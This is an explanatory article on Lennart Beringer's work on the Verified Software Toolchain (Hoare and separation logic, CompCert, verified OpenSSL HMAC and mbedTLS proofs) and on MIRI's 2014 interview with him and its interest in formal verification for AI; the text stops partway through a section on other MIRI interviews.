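# Lennart Beringer, the Verified Software Toolchain and AI safety

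## Who Lennart Beringer is and what verified software means

Lennart Beringer is a computer scientist who specialises in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. At Princeton University he helped develop the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a system for proving that C programs are correct, in which a computer checks every step of each proof. His name comes up in discussions of AI safety because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, interviewed him on 27 May 2014. The interview, *Lennart Beringer on the Verified Software Toolchain*, consists of three questions about VST and comparable projects, none of which concerns AI.

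MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) argued that a proof can give people more confidence in a system than they could otherwise have, but never certainty. An AI that could improve itself would affect the whole world, so MIRI wanted as much confidence as possible that it would be "friendly", MIRI's word for an AI whose behaviour is good for people. MIRI did not expect anyone to verify a whole general AI. It suggested that early systems might consist of layers, with only the top, controlling layer designed to make proofs about it feasible.

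The Beringer interview is part of MIRI's *Conversations* series, whose other guests included Johann Schumann of NASA's software engineering group, the programming-language researcher Benjamin Pierce, and Michael Fisher, who directed a centre for autonomous systems at the University of Liverpool. Some guests did get questions about AI. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, the interviewer described two cultures among AI scientists, one that builds a working system and tries to make it safe near the end, and one that designs for safety from the start, and asked Vassev whether he saw the same split.

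### Research career

Beringer received his doctorate from the University of Edinburgh in 2002. His thesis, *Asynchronous Queue Machines with Explicit Forwarding* (Beringer, 2002), studies idealised asynchronous processors, whose parts do not share a clock. In these processors, one instruction can forward its result directly to another without going through the registers, the processor's small internal stores. A program that misuses forwarding can fail while running. Beringer designed an assembly language that makes forwarding visible to the programmer, and defined mathematically how programs in it run. He also gave the language a type system, a set of rules that a tool can check without running the program, and proved that a program that passes the check cannot fail through misuse of forwarding. Much of his later work follows the same approach for C or Java bytecode.

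As a researcher at Edinburgh and at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, he worked on proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A program's supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys a stated policy, and the recipient's machine checks the proof against the code before running it. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so the supplier does the difficult work. The recipient has to trust the checker and choose a sensible policy, but doesn't have to trust the supplier or the tool that found the proof.

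Beringer applied the idea to properties that matter for code sent between machines. The dblp bibliography page *Lennart Beringer* lists papers from 2004 on certifying how much memory a program consumes, and from 2007 on secure information flow, which concerns whether secret data can influence what an outsider observes. He wrote many of them with Martin Hofmann.

By 2012 he was publishing with Andrew Appel of Princeton. That August he co-chaired the Third International Conference on Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP) at Princeton and edited its proceedings with Amy Felty. He was also associate director of "The Science of Deep Specification", a research programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. He left academic research in 2024 to join the company SkyLabs AI, according to the biography accompanying *Neurosymbolic C++ Verification using Rocq*, a May 2026 talk by Beringer, Haag and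 colleagues. He is a Senior Formal Methods Scientist there and works on combining AI agents with verification tools.

### Testing, specification and proof

Most programmers come to trust a program by testing it. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare described this practice in his 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. The programmer tries particular cases, changes the program where the results are wrong, and after enough varied successes believes that it will always work. Hoare estimated that this often took more than half the time spent on a project. Even a small function can have too many possible inputs to test. One that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years. A proof covers them all at once because it is an argument about the program's text, with the inputs left as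 unknowns.

A proof that a program is correct shows that it meets its specification, a precise statement in logic of what the program must do and what it may assume. If the specification leaves something out, so does the proof. MIRI gave an example from cryptography. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that an attacker could undo his encryption only by factoring a large number, a task that everyone assumes to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricked the user into decrypting a chosen message would have a much easier time. Rabin's theorem was true but did not cover that attack. Such theorems also don't usually cover an attacker who measures the power a computer draws while it decrypts.

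Hoare's contribution, which he credited in essence to earlier work by Robert Floyd, was a notation and a small set of rules for proofs about programs. The modern form of the notation is the Hoare triple:

`{P} C {Q}`

Here C is a piece of program, P (the precondition) is a statement about the values of variables before C runs, and Q (the postcondition) is a statement about them afterwards. The triple means that if P is true at the start and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. A simple case is

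`{x holds n} x := x + 1 {x holds n + 1}`

where `:=` means "becomes". Hoare's rule for assignments proves it by working backwards. To make "x equals n + 1" true after the assignment, put the new value, x + 1, in place of x in that statement. The result is "x + 1 equals n + 1", which is the same as "x equals n", and that is the precondition.

Even this example assumes that n is below the largest integer the computer can store. Hoare listed three things a machine might do when a calculation exceeds that maximum: stop, stay at the maximum, or wrap round to zero. In C, an ordinary 32-bit signed integer goes up to 2,147,483,647, and the language does not define what happens if a program adds one to that. A specification for the C version must therefore require n to be less than 2,147,483,647, and whoever calls the code must prove that it is.

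Hoare's longer example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. When it divides 17 by 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2, and q ends at 3. The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. Each pass lowers r by y and raises y × q by y, so the sum does not change. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y and the invariant still holds, so q and r are the correct quotient and remainder.

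The theorem holds for all non-negative numbers, including y = 0, but with y = 0 the program keeps subtracting zero from r for ever. This does not contradict the theorem, because the triple guarantees a correct answer only if the program finishes. Computer scientists call this guarantee partial correctness. Hoare said that his rules gave no basis for proving termination, and thought it probably better to prove the conditional statement and have the machine give a warning when it hit a limit. VST's core logic also proves partial correctness, so a program can satisfy its VST specification and still run for ever.

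VST adds a guarantee that Hoare's triples lacked. Hoare read a triple as applying only if the program "successfully terminates", so a program that crashed satisfied it too. Beringer told MIRI that VST's logic also covers program safety, by which he meant the absence of abnormal termination, for instance from following a dangling pointer (one that leads to memory no longer in use). Safety in this sense is much narrower than in "AI safety", because a program that does something harmful without crashing still counts as safe.

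### Pointers and the frame rule

Hoare expected the proof about a subroutine to serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that called it, so that a large proof would follow the structure of its program. He also listed pointers among the features that "present real difficulty". A pointer is a variable that contains the address of a cell in memory, and C programs use them everywhere. For decades they were one of the main obstacles to the kind of proof he had in mind.

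With plain variables, the names show that an assignment to x cannot change y. Pointers with different names, however, can hold the same address, which is called aliasing. Let [x] denote the cell whose address is in x, and likewise for [y], with both cells containing 0. After the command `[x] := 1`, [y] still contains 0 if x and y are different addresses. If they are the same address, [y] now contains 1, although y does not appear in the command. A proof in Hoare's original style would have to rule out aliasing for every pair of pointers that mattered, and ten pointers make 45 pairs. Worse, the specification of each subroutine would have to list everything in memory that the subroutine left alone, including data belonging to parts of the program that its author had never seen. As Jensen (2014) explains in *Enabling Concise and Modular Specifications in Separation Logic*, one has to know both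 what data a program changes and what data it leaves unmodified.

Separation logic dealt with this around the turn of the century. In *Separation Logic* (2002), Reynolds presented it as an extension of Hoare's logic that he had developed with Peter O'Hearn and others from early ideas of Rod Burstall. Its assertions describe pieces of memory. For example, `x ↦ n` describes a piece with exactly one cell, at address x, containing n. The new connective is the separating conjunction, `P ∗ Q`, which means that the memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, and that P is true of one part and Q of the other. So `x ↦ n ∗ y ↦ m` implies that x and y are different addresses, without a separate inequality.

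The earlier example now reads

`{x ↦ n} [x] := [x] + 1 {x ↦ n + 1}`

and mentions only the cell that the command uses. The frame rule extends it to larger memories. From `{P} C {Q}` one may conclude `{P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}` for any assertion R, provided that C does not assign to a variable that R mentions. Taking R to be `y ↦ m` gives

`{x ↦ n ∗ y ↦ m} [x] := [x] + 1 {x ↦ n + 1 ∗ y ↦ m}`

which says that the separate cell y is unchanged. Lecture notes for Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification* work through nearly the same case and give the reason in a line: y cannot alias x. R could equally describe a million other cells, and the step would be no longer.

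The rule is sound because a triple in separation logic guarantees that C does not crash when it runs in a memory containing only the cells described by P. Using any other existing cell would make it crash, so C must keep to those cells and any new ones it allocates, and it cannot touch whatever R describes. If x and y are the same address, no memory satisfies the precondition, and the conclusion does not apply. The caller, who usually has the necessary information, must therefore show that the cells are separate.

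O'Hearn later extended the logic to programs that run several threads at once. The proof for each thread deals only with that thread's part of memory, and threads can pass parts to one another. VST uses a descendant of that version. Separation logic works best on lists, trees and other structures that divide into separate pieces. Graphs take more effort because their parts can share memory cells.

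### Proof assistants and verified compilers

Published proofs sometimes contain mistakes. MIRI cited a digital signature scheme from 2007 that came with a four-page proof of security. Two years later, other researchers broke the scheme, and the proof turned out to contain an error. Proofs about programs are especially prone to mistakes because they are long and tedious, with many small cases, and few people want to read them.

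A proof assistant is a program that helps people write proofs and checks them. VST uses one called Rocq, known until recently as Coq. The user states a theorem and then gives commands that break it into smaller goals, for example by induction or by applying a theorem already proved. Automation can find some of the steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the finished proof against the rules of the logic. A bug in the automation can waste the user's time, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote in 2005, in a passage that MIRI reprinted, that if the underlying axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because the extra steps do not add chances of failure. This is true of machine-checked proofs but not of proofs on paper.

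Programmers prove things about source code, but a compiler translates that code into the instructions a processor executes, often rearranging or deleting parts of it for speed. A mistake in the compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. Hoare wrote in 1969 that people could rely heavily on a proof about a program once they had also shown that the compiler and the hardware were correct.

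The compiler part is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues began in 2005 at the French research institute INRIA. They wrote it in Rocq together with a proof that the compiled code behaves as the source program does. This theorem holds only if the source program does nothing that C leaves undefined, such as following an invalid pointer. A separation logic proof that the program is safe meets this condition, so CompCert's theorem applies to that program.

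In a talk about the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), *Compositional verification of modular C programs using VST and VSU*, Beringer (2021) said that the project rests on the work of Floyd and Hoare, O'Hearn and Reynolds, and Leroy. According to Princeton University's project page, *Verified Software Toolchain*, the project aims to ensure that whatever a programmer proves at the top of the chain holds for the machine-language program at the bottom.

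## What the Toolchain's proofs show, in theory and on real C programs

Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiable C*, the manual for VST's program logic, introduce the system with a small C function called `sumarray`, which adds up the elements of an array. It takes the array `a` and its length `n`, sets a counter `i` and a running total `s` to zero, runs the loop

`while (i < n) { s += a[i]; i++; }`

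and returns `s`. The elements and the total are unsigned 32-bit integers, which go from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The counter and the length are signed.

### From C source to assembly code

A proof about `sumarray` begins with clightgen, a tool that comes with CompCert. It turns the C file into a syntax tree in Clight, a simplified form of C, and writes the tree to a Rocq file. Clight doesn't allow one line to do several things, so clightgen splits such lines. For example, `x=a[b[i]]` becomes `t=b[i]` followed by `x=a[t]`. Verifiable C handles most of C, but not `goto`, casts between integers and pointers, or assignments that copy a whole structure.

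The user then writes a mathematical model of what the function should compute, without mentioning C. For `sumarray`, the model is the sum of a list of integers, and this sum can be arbitrarily large. A separate specification connects the model to the C function through a precondition and a postcondition in separation logic. The precondition requires the array's length to be between 0 and 2,147,483,647, every element to fit in an unsigned 32-bit integer, and the array to be in memory that the function may read. The postcondition is that the array is unchanged and the function returns `Int.repr (sum_Z contents)`, where `sum_Z contents` is the sum from the model and `Int.repr` keeps its lowest 32 bits.

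To prove that the code meets this specification, the user supplies the loop invariant that `s` equals the sum of the first `i` elements, modulo 2^32. VST's automation works through the code one statement at a time and leaves the user with whatever it cannot prove. The proof must also show that the signed counter `i` never overflows, which is easy because `i` is less than `n` whenever the loop adds 1 to it. The total `s` needs no such proof, because C defines unsigned arithmetic as wrapping around to zero.

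A VST proof is a derivation in a logic, and a logic for C could easily contain an unsound rule. To guard against this, VST's developers based the logic on CompCert's operational semantics of C, which describes mathematically what each statement does to variables and memory, one step at a time. A triple in VST is a statement about these steps, so each rule of Verifiable C is a theorem about them, proved in Rocq. Together these proofs make up the soundness proof, which could not have been completed if any rule were unsound.

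*An Iris Instance for Verifying CompCert C Programs* (Mansky and Du, 2024) compares VST with VeriFast and VerCors, which leave much of the proving to automatic solvers and are much easier to use. These two tools apply essentially the same logic to C and Java, but neither is based on a formal semantics of either language, so users have to trust that the rules are correct.

CompCert's correctness proof uses the same semantics of C. The two proofs are joined in Rocq, so any observable property that a user proves about a C program in Verifiable C also holds for the assembly code that CompCert produces. For `sumarray`, this means the assembly code returns the lowest 32 bits of the sum.

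### What users still have to trust

Some things must be right for the conclusion to hold even though the proof does not check them. They make up the trusted computing base. The list that Ye, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG*, give for a chain of this kind is short:

- the statement of the theorem, including the specification and every definition it uses
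- the mathematical model of the assembly language
- Rocq's kernel, the OCaml compiler that compiled Rocq, and the OCaml compiler that compiled that compiler

The theorem also assumes that the processor behaves as the model of its assembly language describes, and it does not cover faulty memory. It starts from the syntax tree, so a mistake in the preprocessing that turned the C file into that tree would go unnoticed.

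The semantics of C is not on the list because it is only an interface between two proofs, one about the program and one about the compiler, and Rocq checks both. Suppose that CompCert's semantics had "+" and "−" the wrong way round. A programmer who wrote `s += a[i]` could not then prove that `sumarray` adds. A program that provably adds would have to use "−", which CompCert, following the same semantics, would translate into an addition instruction, so the machine code would still add. This no longer works if the user compiles the program with GCC or Clang, as most people do. The compiler then joins the trusted base, and CompCert's semantics has to agree with the C that the compiler implements.

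Rocq cannot check whether the specification is what the user wanted. Given the array [4294967295, 2], `sumarray` returns 1, although both elements are within the permitted range and their sum is 4,294,967,297, or 2^32 + 1. This is correct because the specification asks for the sum modulo 2^32, but a user who expected the ordinary sum would get a wrong answer from a proved program. The manual's chapter on specifications opens with a remark adapted from the computer scientist J. J. Horning, that a program without a specification "cannot be incorrect, it can only be surprising", and this example shows that a program with a specification can surprise people too. The manual warns that the caller of `sumarray` will probably have to prove that the true sum fits in 32 bits before the postcondition is much use.

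### Linking separately compiled modules

CompCert's original theorem was about whole programs, but real C programs consist of many files, which programmers compile separately and link with libraries that others compiled.

Pointers make this difficult. Suppose a function `f` in one file has a local variable `x` and passes the address of `x` to a function `g` in another file. The compiled code keeps `x` in `f`'s stack frame, the memory set aside for that call to `f`. If the compiler runs out of registers, it stores temporary values in the same frame. `g` is allowed to change `x`, but if it changes the temporary values, `f` will go wrong. CompCert's proof assumed that outside functions would leave such values alone. It did not show that code compiled by CompCert would do the same for the functions that called it, so a user could not combine the proofs of two modules.

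Beringer and others had a partial solution in 2014, which worked as long as the code outside the module was not compiled. *Compositional CompCert* (2015), by Gordon Stewart, Beringer, Santiago Cuellar and Appel, removed that restriction. For each module, their proof separates the memory the module controls from the memory controlled by everything else. It shows that compiled code follows the same rules for other modules' memory that it relies on them to follow for its own. When `f` passes a pointer to `g`, any memory `g` can reach through that pointer is no longer private to `f`, and later stages of the compiler may rearrange that memory but may not optimise it away.

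The theorem also covers programs that mix C with handwritten assembly, because modules in both languages behave the same way from outside. Each runs, stops when it calls another module, and resumes when the call returns. The team did not have to change how CompCert 2.1 compiles programs. The compiler already did what was needed, but its original theorem was too weak to show it.

Proofs about source code need linking as well, and the main construction for this is the Verified Software Unit (VSU), which Beringer published as sole author in 2021. A VSU consists of a C module, specifications of the functions it provides and of those it needs from elsewhere, and a proof that the provided functions meet their specifications if the needed ones meet theirs. Two units can be linked when what one provides meets what the other needs. Units can also hide their data structures. A user of a queue module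 may know that a pointer leads to a queue containing 3, 5 and 8 without knowing whether the module stores them in an array or a linked list. The module's author can then switch between them without breaking anyone else's proof.

At the assembly level, VST guarantees how the program behaves, but as Abate, Liotati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preserving Separation Logic Specifications through Compilation*, it does not give the compiled code a separation logic specification that somebody could use in a proof about another piece of assembly. For example, the source specification of a program that adds 1 to `x` mentions only `x`, but the compiled code loads `x` into one register, puts 1 in another, adds them and stores the result. Any caller that had kept something in those registers would lose it, so a specification of the compiled code has to include them.

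Abate and colleagues proved that, for one compiler, every source specification carries over to a specification of this kind, including when modules are compiled separately and linked. Their example has two modules whose functions take turns reducing a shared counter until it reaches zero. The compiler translates a very small language into an idealised assembly language with no call stack, and does not optimise. The result does not cover C, and Beringer was not involved in it.

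### OpenSSL's HMAC

One way to reduce the risk of a bad specification is to prove something about the specification itself. Beringer, Petcher and colleagues (2015), in *Verified correctness and security of OpenSSL HMAC*, did this for a piece of widely used cryptography. HMAC allows the receiver of a message to check that it came from someone who has a shared secret key. The sender computes a tag from the key and the message, and the receiver computes it again and compares. With k as the key, already padded to a fixed length, and m as the message, the tag is

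`HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))`

where H is the hash function SHA-256, `opad` and `ipad` are fixed constants, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

The team first proved that the C code computes this function, as the US federal standard defines it. They then proved that the function is pseudorandom, which means roughly that its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers make this exact with a game. An attacker sends questions to a box that contains either HMAC with a random key or a truly random function, and then answers yes or no. The attacker's advantage is the difference between the probability of a yes in the first case and in the second. The theorem puts a limit on it:

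`Adv(HMAC) ≤ A₁ + A₂ + A₃`

All three terms on the right concern SHA-256. A₁ is an attacker's advantage in a similar game against its compression function, which mixes one block of the message into the running result. A₂ is the probability of finding two inputs with the same hash when the key is unknown. A₃ is like A₁, but with the compression function's two inputs swapped and an attacker who can alter the secret key in chosen ways. Cryptographers generally assume that all three are tiny, but the paper's diagram of the whole argument labels these assumptions "nobody knows how to prove this".

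Other cryptographers, Daniel Bernstein and separately Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, had argued that guarantees based on this type of security definition have little practical value because they don't properly account for what an attacker can compute in advance. Beringer and colleagues wrote that this "may well be true". Their proof is modular, so adopting a better definition would mean replacing only the current one and the security proof that depends on it.

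The C code for HMAC has 134 lines, and its correctness proof has 2,832 lines of Rocq, or about 21 for each line of C. The proof that HMAC is pseudorandom took only 377 lines. The largest part, at 4,010 lines, showed that the programmers' description of HMAC is equivalent to the cryptographers' description, which differs in how it pads messages and in using bits instead of bytes.

The security proof requires that padding never make two different messages identical, but the conversion from bits to bytes broke this requirement. Because the C program measures messages in whole bytes, the team restricted the theorem to messages of that kind. The original paper proof had dealt with padding in one sentence. The team could not estimate the working time involved, because they were also using the project to find out how to improve VST.

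They verified OpenSSL 0.9.1c, which dates from March 1999, sixteen years before the paper appeared. That version lacks the "engines" of later ones, an object system that would have complicated the proof, and they simplified the code further by fixing the hash function as SHA-256. The theorem rules out buffer overruns, but not leaks through timing or power consumption, hardware faults induced by an attacker, or secrets left in memory after use.

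Several people's work went into this result. Appel (2015) had already verified the SHA-256 code alone, with 6,574 lines of Rocq for 248 lines of C. Leroy's group supplied the compiler and its proof, and Adam Petcher and Greg Morrisett had built the framework for the cryptographic part. Beringer is the first of the HMAC paper's four authors, but the paper does not record who wrote which proof.

### A random number generator and a web server

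Cryptographic keys have to be unpredictable, so software uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a small amount of true randomness into a long stream. Testing is a poor way to check such a generator, because one with a back door can pass every statistical test and still be predictable to its designer. A US standard once included a generator, Dual EC, in which the National Security Agency allegedly planted such a back door. When Petcher later tried to prove Dual EC secure in a proof assistant, he ended up with a theorem that could not be proved, which exposed the weakness.

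Ye and colleagues verified the mbedTLS 2.1.1 implementation of HMAC-DRBG, another of the standard generators. The generator keeps a secret key k and a block of bits v. To produce output, it repeatedly replaces v with HMAC(k, v) and releases each new v, then changes k afterwards. They proved that the C code follows the standard. They also proved that an attacker with realistic computing power cannot tell the output from random bits, provided the attacker fixes the requests in advance and the same assumptions about SHA-256 hold.

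The security theorem also assumes that k and v are perfectly random at the start. The team did not prove the security of the function that creates them, or of the one that later mixes in fresh randomness. This omission is serious because poor starting values had already let researchers break large numbers of RSA keys. A less obvious gap is that the HMAC proof was for OpenSSL's code and the generator proof was for mbedTLS's, so the complete theorem is about a program with the two "stapled together", as Katherine Ye and colleagues put it. The proof again doesn't cover side channels. Ye was the first author and Beringer the fourth of six.

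The third case, an HTTP key-value server, is different because a server is not supposed to finish. Under partial correctness, even a server that ran forever without answering anyone would satisfy a postcondition about its final state. In 2021, Hengchu Zhang and colleagues, including Beringer, therefore specified their server with interaction trees, which describe what a program may send and receive at each point and can be infinite. The server stores values under names and returns them on request, using part of the HTTP protocol. The proof relates the C code's network operations to the tree. The proof still depends on the operating system's network calls meeting their specifications, which was much less of an issue for HMAC, a function that only reads and writes memory.

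### VST on Iris

Until recently, VST used a separation logic framework that its own developers had written. The framework was hard to maintain, and nearly all the work built on it was specific to C. Mansky and Du, at the University of Illinois Chicago, replaced it with Iris, a framework in Rocq that researchers use for many programming languages. They proved all the rules of Verifiable C again in Iris, and the code for the program logic shrank from about 67,000 lines to about 44,000.

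The rebuilt logic did not require users to trust anything new. Its soundness theorem uses exactly the same definition of a safe program, and Rocq checked the new proofs as it had checked the old ones. The automation was less complete when Mansky and Du published their paper. Of VST's 20 basic examples, 13 worked, including `sumarray`, and bugs in the rewritten proof commands held up the rest. The soundness theorem covers only single-threaded programs, because CompCert's semantics covers only those.

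Princeton University's *Releases* page describes version 3.0beta2, from April 2024, as the first full beta of "VST on Iris". VST is still under development. The package index of Rocq (2026) lists version 3.2beta, published on 7 September 2026, which works with CompCert 3.16 and 3.17.

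## What Beringer told MIRI in 2014

Most of the results described so far did not exist when MIRI interviewed Beringer in May 2014. The HMAC proof and the theorem about separately compiled modules came out in 2015, and Verified Software Units in 2021. The interview is mainly useful as a record of what Beringer, one of VST's developers, thought VST could do at the time and where he expected it to lead. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned AI, so the interview is no guide to his opinion of it.

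### Beringer's account of the project

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, began by asking what VST had achieved and what Beringer hoped to add in the next year or two. Beringer described the program logic and its two guarantees, partial correctness and program safety. The project also had a shape analysis, a tool that automatically checks properties such as whether a pointer still leads to a well-formed linked list. VST's developers had proved this tool sound in Rocq. Users had to construct proofs of other properties with the help of automation, and an important aim of the research was to make that automation stronger and faster.

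Beringer described one unsolved problem in detail, the linking of separately compiled modules. He said it was "far from easy" to let modules share pointers while allowing a compiler to move or delete the data those pointers refer to. He and three colleagues published their solution the following year.

Muehlhauser did not ask about the limits of verification, and Beringer stated only a few. He mentioned the compiler problem and the need for more automation, and said that VST would probably interest people writing high-assurance software or "medium-scale" software such as cryptographic libraries. A specialist would know from the term "partial correctness" that the logic does not prove that programs finish, but Beringer did not explain this. He also did not say that a specification can be wrong, that the proofs assume working hardware, or that they do not cover secrets leaking through timing.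 These limits all follow from how VST works, and his later papers on cryptography discuss some of them.

Sixteen days earlier, Muehlhauser had asked another specialist directly about limits. In MIRI's *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*, Pierce gave a well-engineered but unverified operating system 1 on a scale of security, and a fully verified one 8. He did not give it a 10 because every proof rests on assumptions, such as the hardware behaving correctly, which might not be true if the attacker has "a hair dryer and physical access to the CPU". Pierce was helping to design SAFE, a combination of new hardware and software meant to resist cyberattacks. His team had proved the central mechanisms correct only in simplified models and was testing larger parts with random inputs. He guessed that a finished SAFE would get about 4.

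Muehlhauser objected that many security failures come from dangers that nobody thought to include in the specification. Pierce accepted that a proof does not remove those dangers. He still expected verified systems to be more secure, because writing a specification forces someone to think carefully about what the system should do. The proof then helps find mistakes in both the specification and the program.

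Finally, Muehlhauser asked Beringer about similar projects. Beringer knew of no other project that combined an equally expressive logic for a mainstream language, a machine-checked soundness proof, a verified optimising compiler and enough automation for nontrivial programs. Microsoft Research had tools, including VCC and Dafny, with what he called "excellent proof automation". These tools use solvers, programs that decide automatically whether a logical formula can be true, for much of the work. But Microsoft had no machine-checkable proof that the tools' rules were sound, so a mistake in a rule could cause a tool to accept a faulty program. Ten years later, Mansky and Du described the same trade-off between VST and its more automated rivals.

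He also mentioned translation validation, a way to avoid verifying every part of a compiler. Each time the compiler runs, a checker compares the program before and after a compilation step. The developers then need to prove only that the checker is correct, which can be much easier than proving that a complicated optimisation is. CompCert uses this method for register allocation, the step that decides which values to keep in the processor's registers.

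### His expectations and what followed

Muehlhauser also asked how the world would be different in ten years for programmers and others if VST kept receiving funding and making good progress. Beringer answered with a list of people who might benefit. He gave no dates or numbers and often wrote "may" or "could", so readers can compare his answer with what happened but cannot score it as a forecast.

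Cryptographic libraries are the clearest success. In 2015 and 2017, Beringer and his colleagues published proofs about OpenSSL's HMAC and the mbedTLS random number generator, which show that VST can handle this kind of software. But he had named the people who write such libraries as likely users of VST, and in both cases researchers verified code that other people had already written. The proofs are therefore not evidence that library writers have started using VST.

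He also had in mind developers who use code synthesis, in which a tool generates a program from a description of what it should do. Verifying the generator once, instead of every program it generates, would ensure that all its output is correct according to VST's logic. The HMAC, random number generator and web server proofs all concern handwritten code, so they do not test this idea.

Beringer expected system designers to benefit from richer interfaces between components. The header file for a C function gives only its name and the types of its inputs and output. A function that always returned zero would fit the header for `sumarray`. A VST specification also requires the result to be the sum of the array's elements modulo 2^32. Beringer thought that with interfaces like this, designers could replace one component with another that met the same specification and be sure that the whole system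 would still work.

His own Verified Software Units later made this possible for C modules. For example, a programmer can switch a queue from an array to a linked list. The guarantee covers only what is in the specification. A replacement queue could be a thousand times slower and still meet the specification, because a functional correctness proof does not limit running time.

Work on threads took longer. In 2014 Beringer was collaborating with Leroy and others to extend CompCert's proof to threads that share memory. A decade later, the rebuilt VST's soundness theorem still covered only single-threaded programs.

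Beringer also thought that teachers of operating systems or networks might use specifications to divide a course into units and to explain what each layer of a system assumes about the others. The textbook that followed was about verification itself. In *New and updated Software Foundations titles*, Pierce (2020) announced a fifth volume of *Software Foundations*, a series of electronic textbooks that he edits. The volume, called *Verifiable C* like the manual, is a hands-on tutorial on proving real C programs correct with VST. Andrew Appel and Qinxiang Cao wrote it, and Beringer became the third author in 2021.

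The book begins with `sumarray`, then moves on to a function that reverses a linked list. Students complete the proofs in Rocq, and the harder exercises take half an hour or more. Appel and colleagues describe the series as widely used for self-study and university courses, and Princeton University's *Software Foundations* (2023) lists the volume among the texts for a course that spring. Students can therefore learn VST much more easily than in 2014, but Beringer had suggested something different, using specifications to teach operating systems.

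### Why MIRI was interested in verification

MIRI gave no reason for choosing Beringer, although it sometimes gave one for other guests. For example, ten days after his interview, MIRI's *Allan Friedman on cybersecurity and cyberwar* (2014) explained that the regulatory and social problems of cyberwar might overlap with those of advanced autonomous AI.

Muehlhauser had described the series' general purpose in MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014). He wanted to test MIRI's assumptions on people who might disagree, learn things that could affect its strategy, and get to know researchers who might one day contribute. Each interview also took only a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 for an in-depth analysis. MIRI had published 16 interviews in the second half of 2013, and Muehlhauser planned at least four a month for 2014.

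MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) puts the number of interviews that year at 54. Their subjects ranged from space colonisation to computational social choice, so the choice of any one guest is weak evidence about MIRI's priorities. Two weeks after the Beringer interview, *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) confirmed MIRI's 2013 decision to do less research on strategy and more technical research of its own. Around then MIRI also made the interviews a lower priority because of "apparent diminishing returns".

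MIRI's interest in verification itself is easier to explain, because Muehlhauser had written two posts about it. In one of them, MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (August 2013), he summarised a common view about AI and reliability. Testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but people who also understand how it works inside can use further methods, including formal verification in some cases. A neural network is hard to understand because what it has learned is a large collection of numbers, and reading them doesn't show people why it gives a particular answer. Systems that reason with written logical rules are easier to inspect, but AI's most powerful methods tended to be the least transparent. Muehlhauser suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in making the others more transparent.

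He was not sure this view was right. A system with 200 logical rules may be easy to read, but he asked whether that advantage would last at 100,000 rules. He also quoted John Fox, who wrote in 1993 that the guarantees of formal methods are only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions a system will meet. He quoted Bowen and Hinchey too, who pointed out that even in one of the best-known successes of formal methods, engineers had applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

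In his second post, which MIRI published that October, he argued that proofs never bring certainty. He described the specification as an especially hard problem for AI, because specifying "friendliness" requires a good deal of philosophy, and he called humans "notoriously bad" at philosophy. He nevertheless claimed that a Friendly AI without a proof of correctness "definitely won't work". This is much stronger than saying that proofs are useful, and he did not argue for it.

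### Verifying only the top layer

Muehlhauser developed the October post's idea of verifying only an AI's top control layer in a conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student (paraphrased in MIRI 2014). He imagined an AI that used whatever methods worked for vision and movement, but had a fairly small, formally verified core that made its decisions. He based this on seL4, a verified operating system kernel that can run unverified drivers and other software. The AI's core might be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4. Even with a verified core, he said, someone would have to decide what values the AI should have.

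Earlier in the conversation, Steinhardt had said that researchers were already fairly good at proving that programs meet formal requirements. He thought finding requirements that match what people want was much harder, and that few researchers worked on it because they saw no good approach. He was also not certain that AI systems needed safety proofs.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why he would treat some parts of an AI more strictly than others. He worried most about the parts that choose actions or change the AI's own code, since one mistake in changing the code could permanently alter the AI's purpose. He worried less about a vision system trained on data, because it supplies information and does not make decisions. He did not think testing would be enough for the critical parts. A thousand successful trials are good evidence about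 the next one if it is of the same kind, but a superintelligent AI would face situations unlike any in its tests.

Steinhardt doubted that intelligence needs a separate part for decisions. He said that almost no decision in the brain comes from one place, and that people can lose parts of the brain while the rest keeps working. If an AI is like this, developers have no small top layer to verify. Today's large language models are closer to his picture than to Muehlhauser's, because the same trained network interprets the input and chooses the response.

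### The interviews that covered AI

Muehlhauser asked other verification researchers the questions about AI that he did not ask Beringer. In MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, he asked Tacchella, of the University of Genoa, about a 2009 paper by Tacchella and Luca Pulina. The paper showed how to prove that a small neural network's output stays between two chosen limits for every input in a given range, and did so for a trained network.

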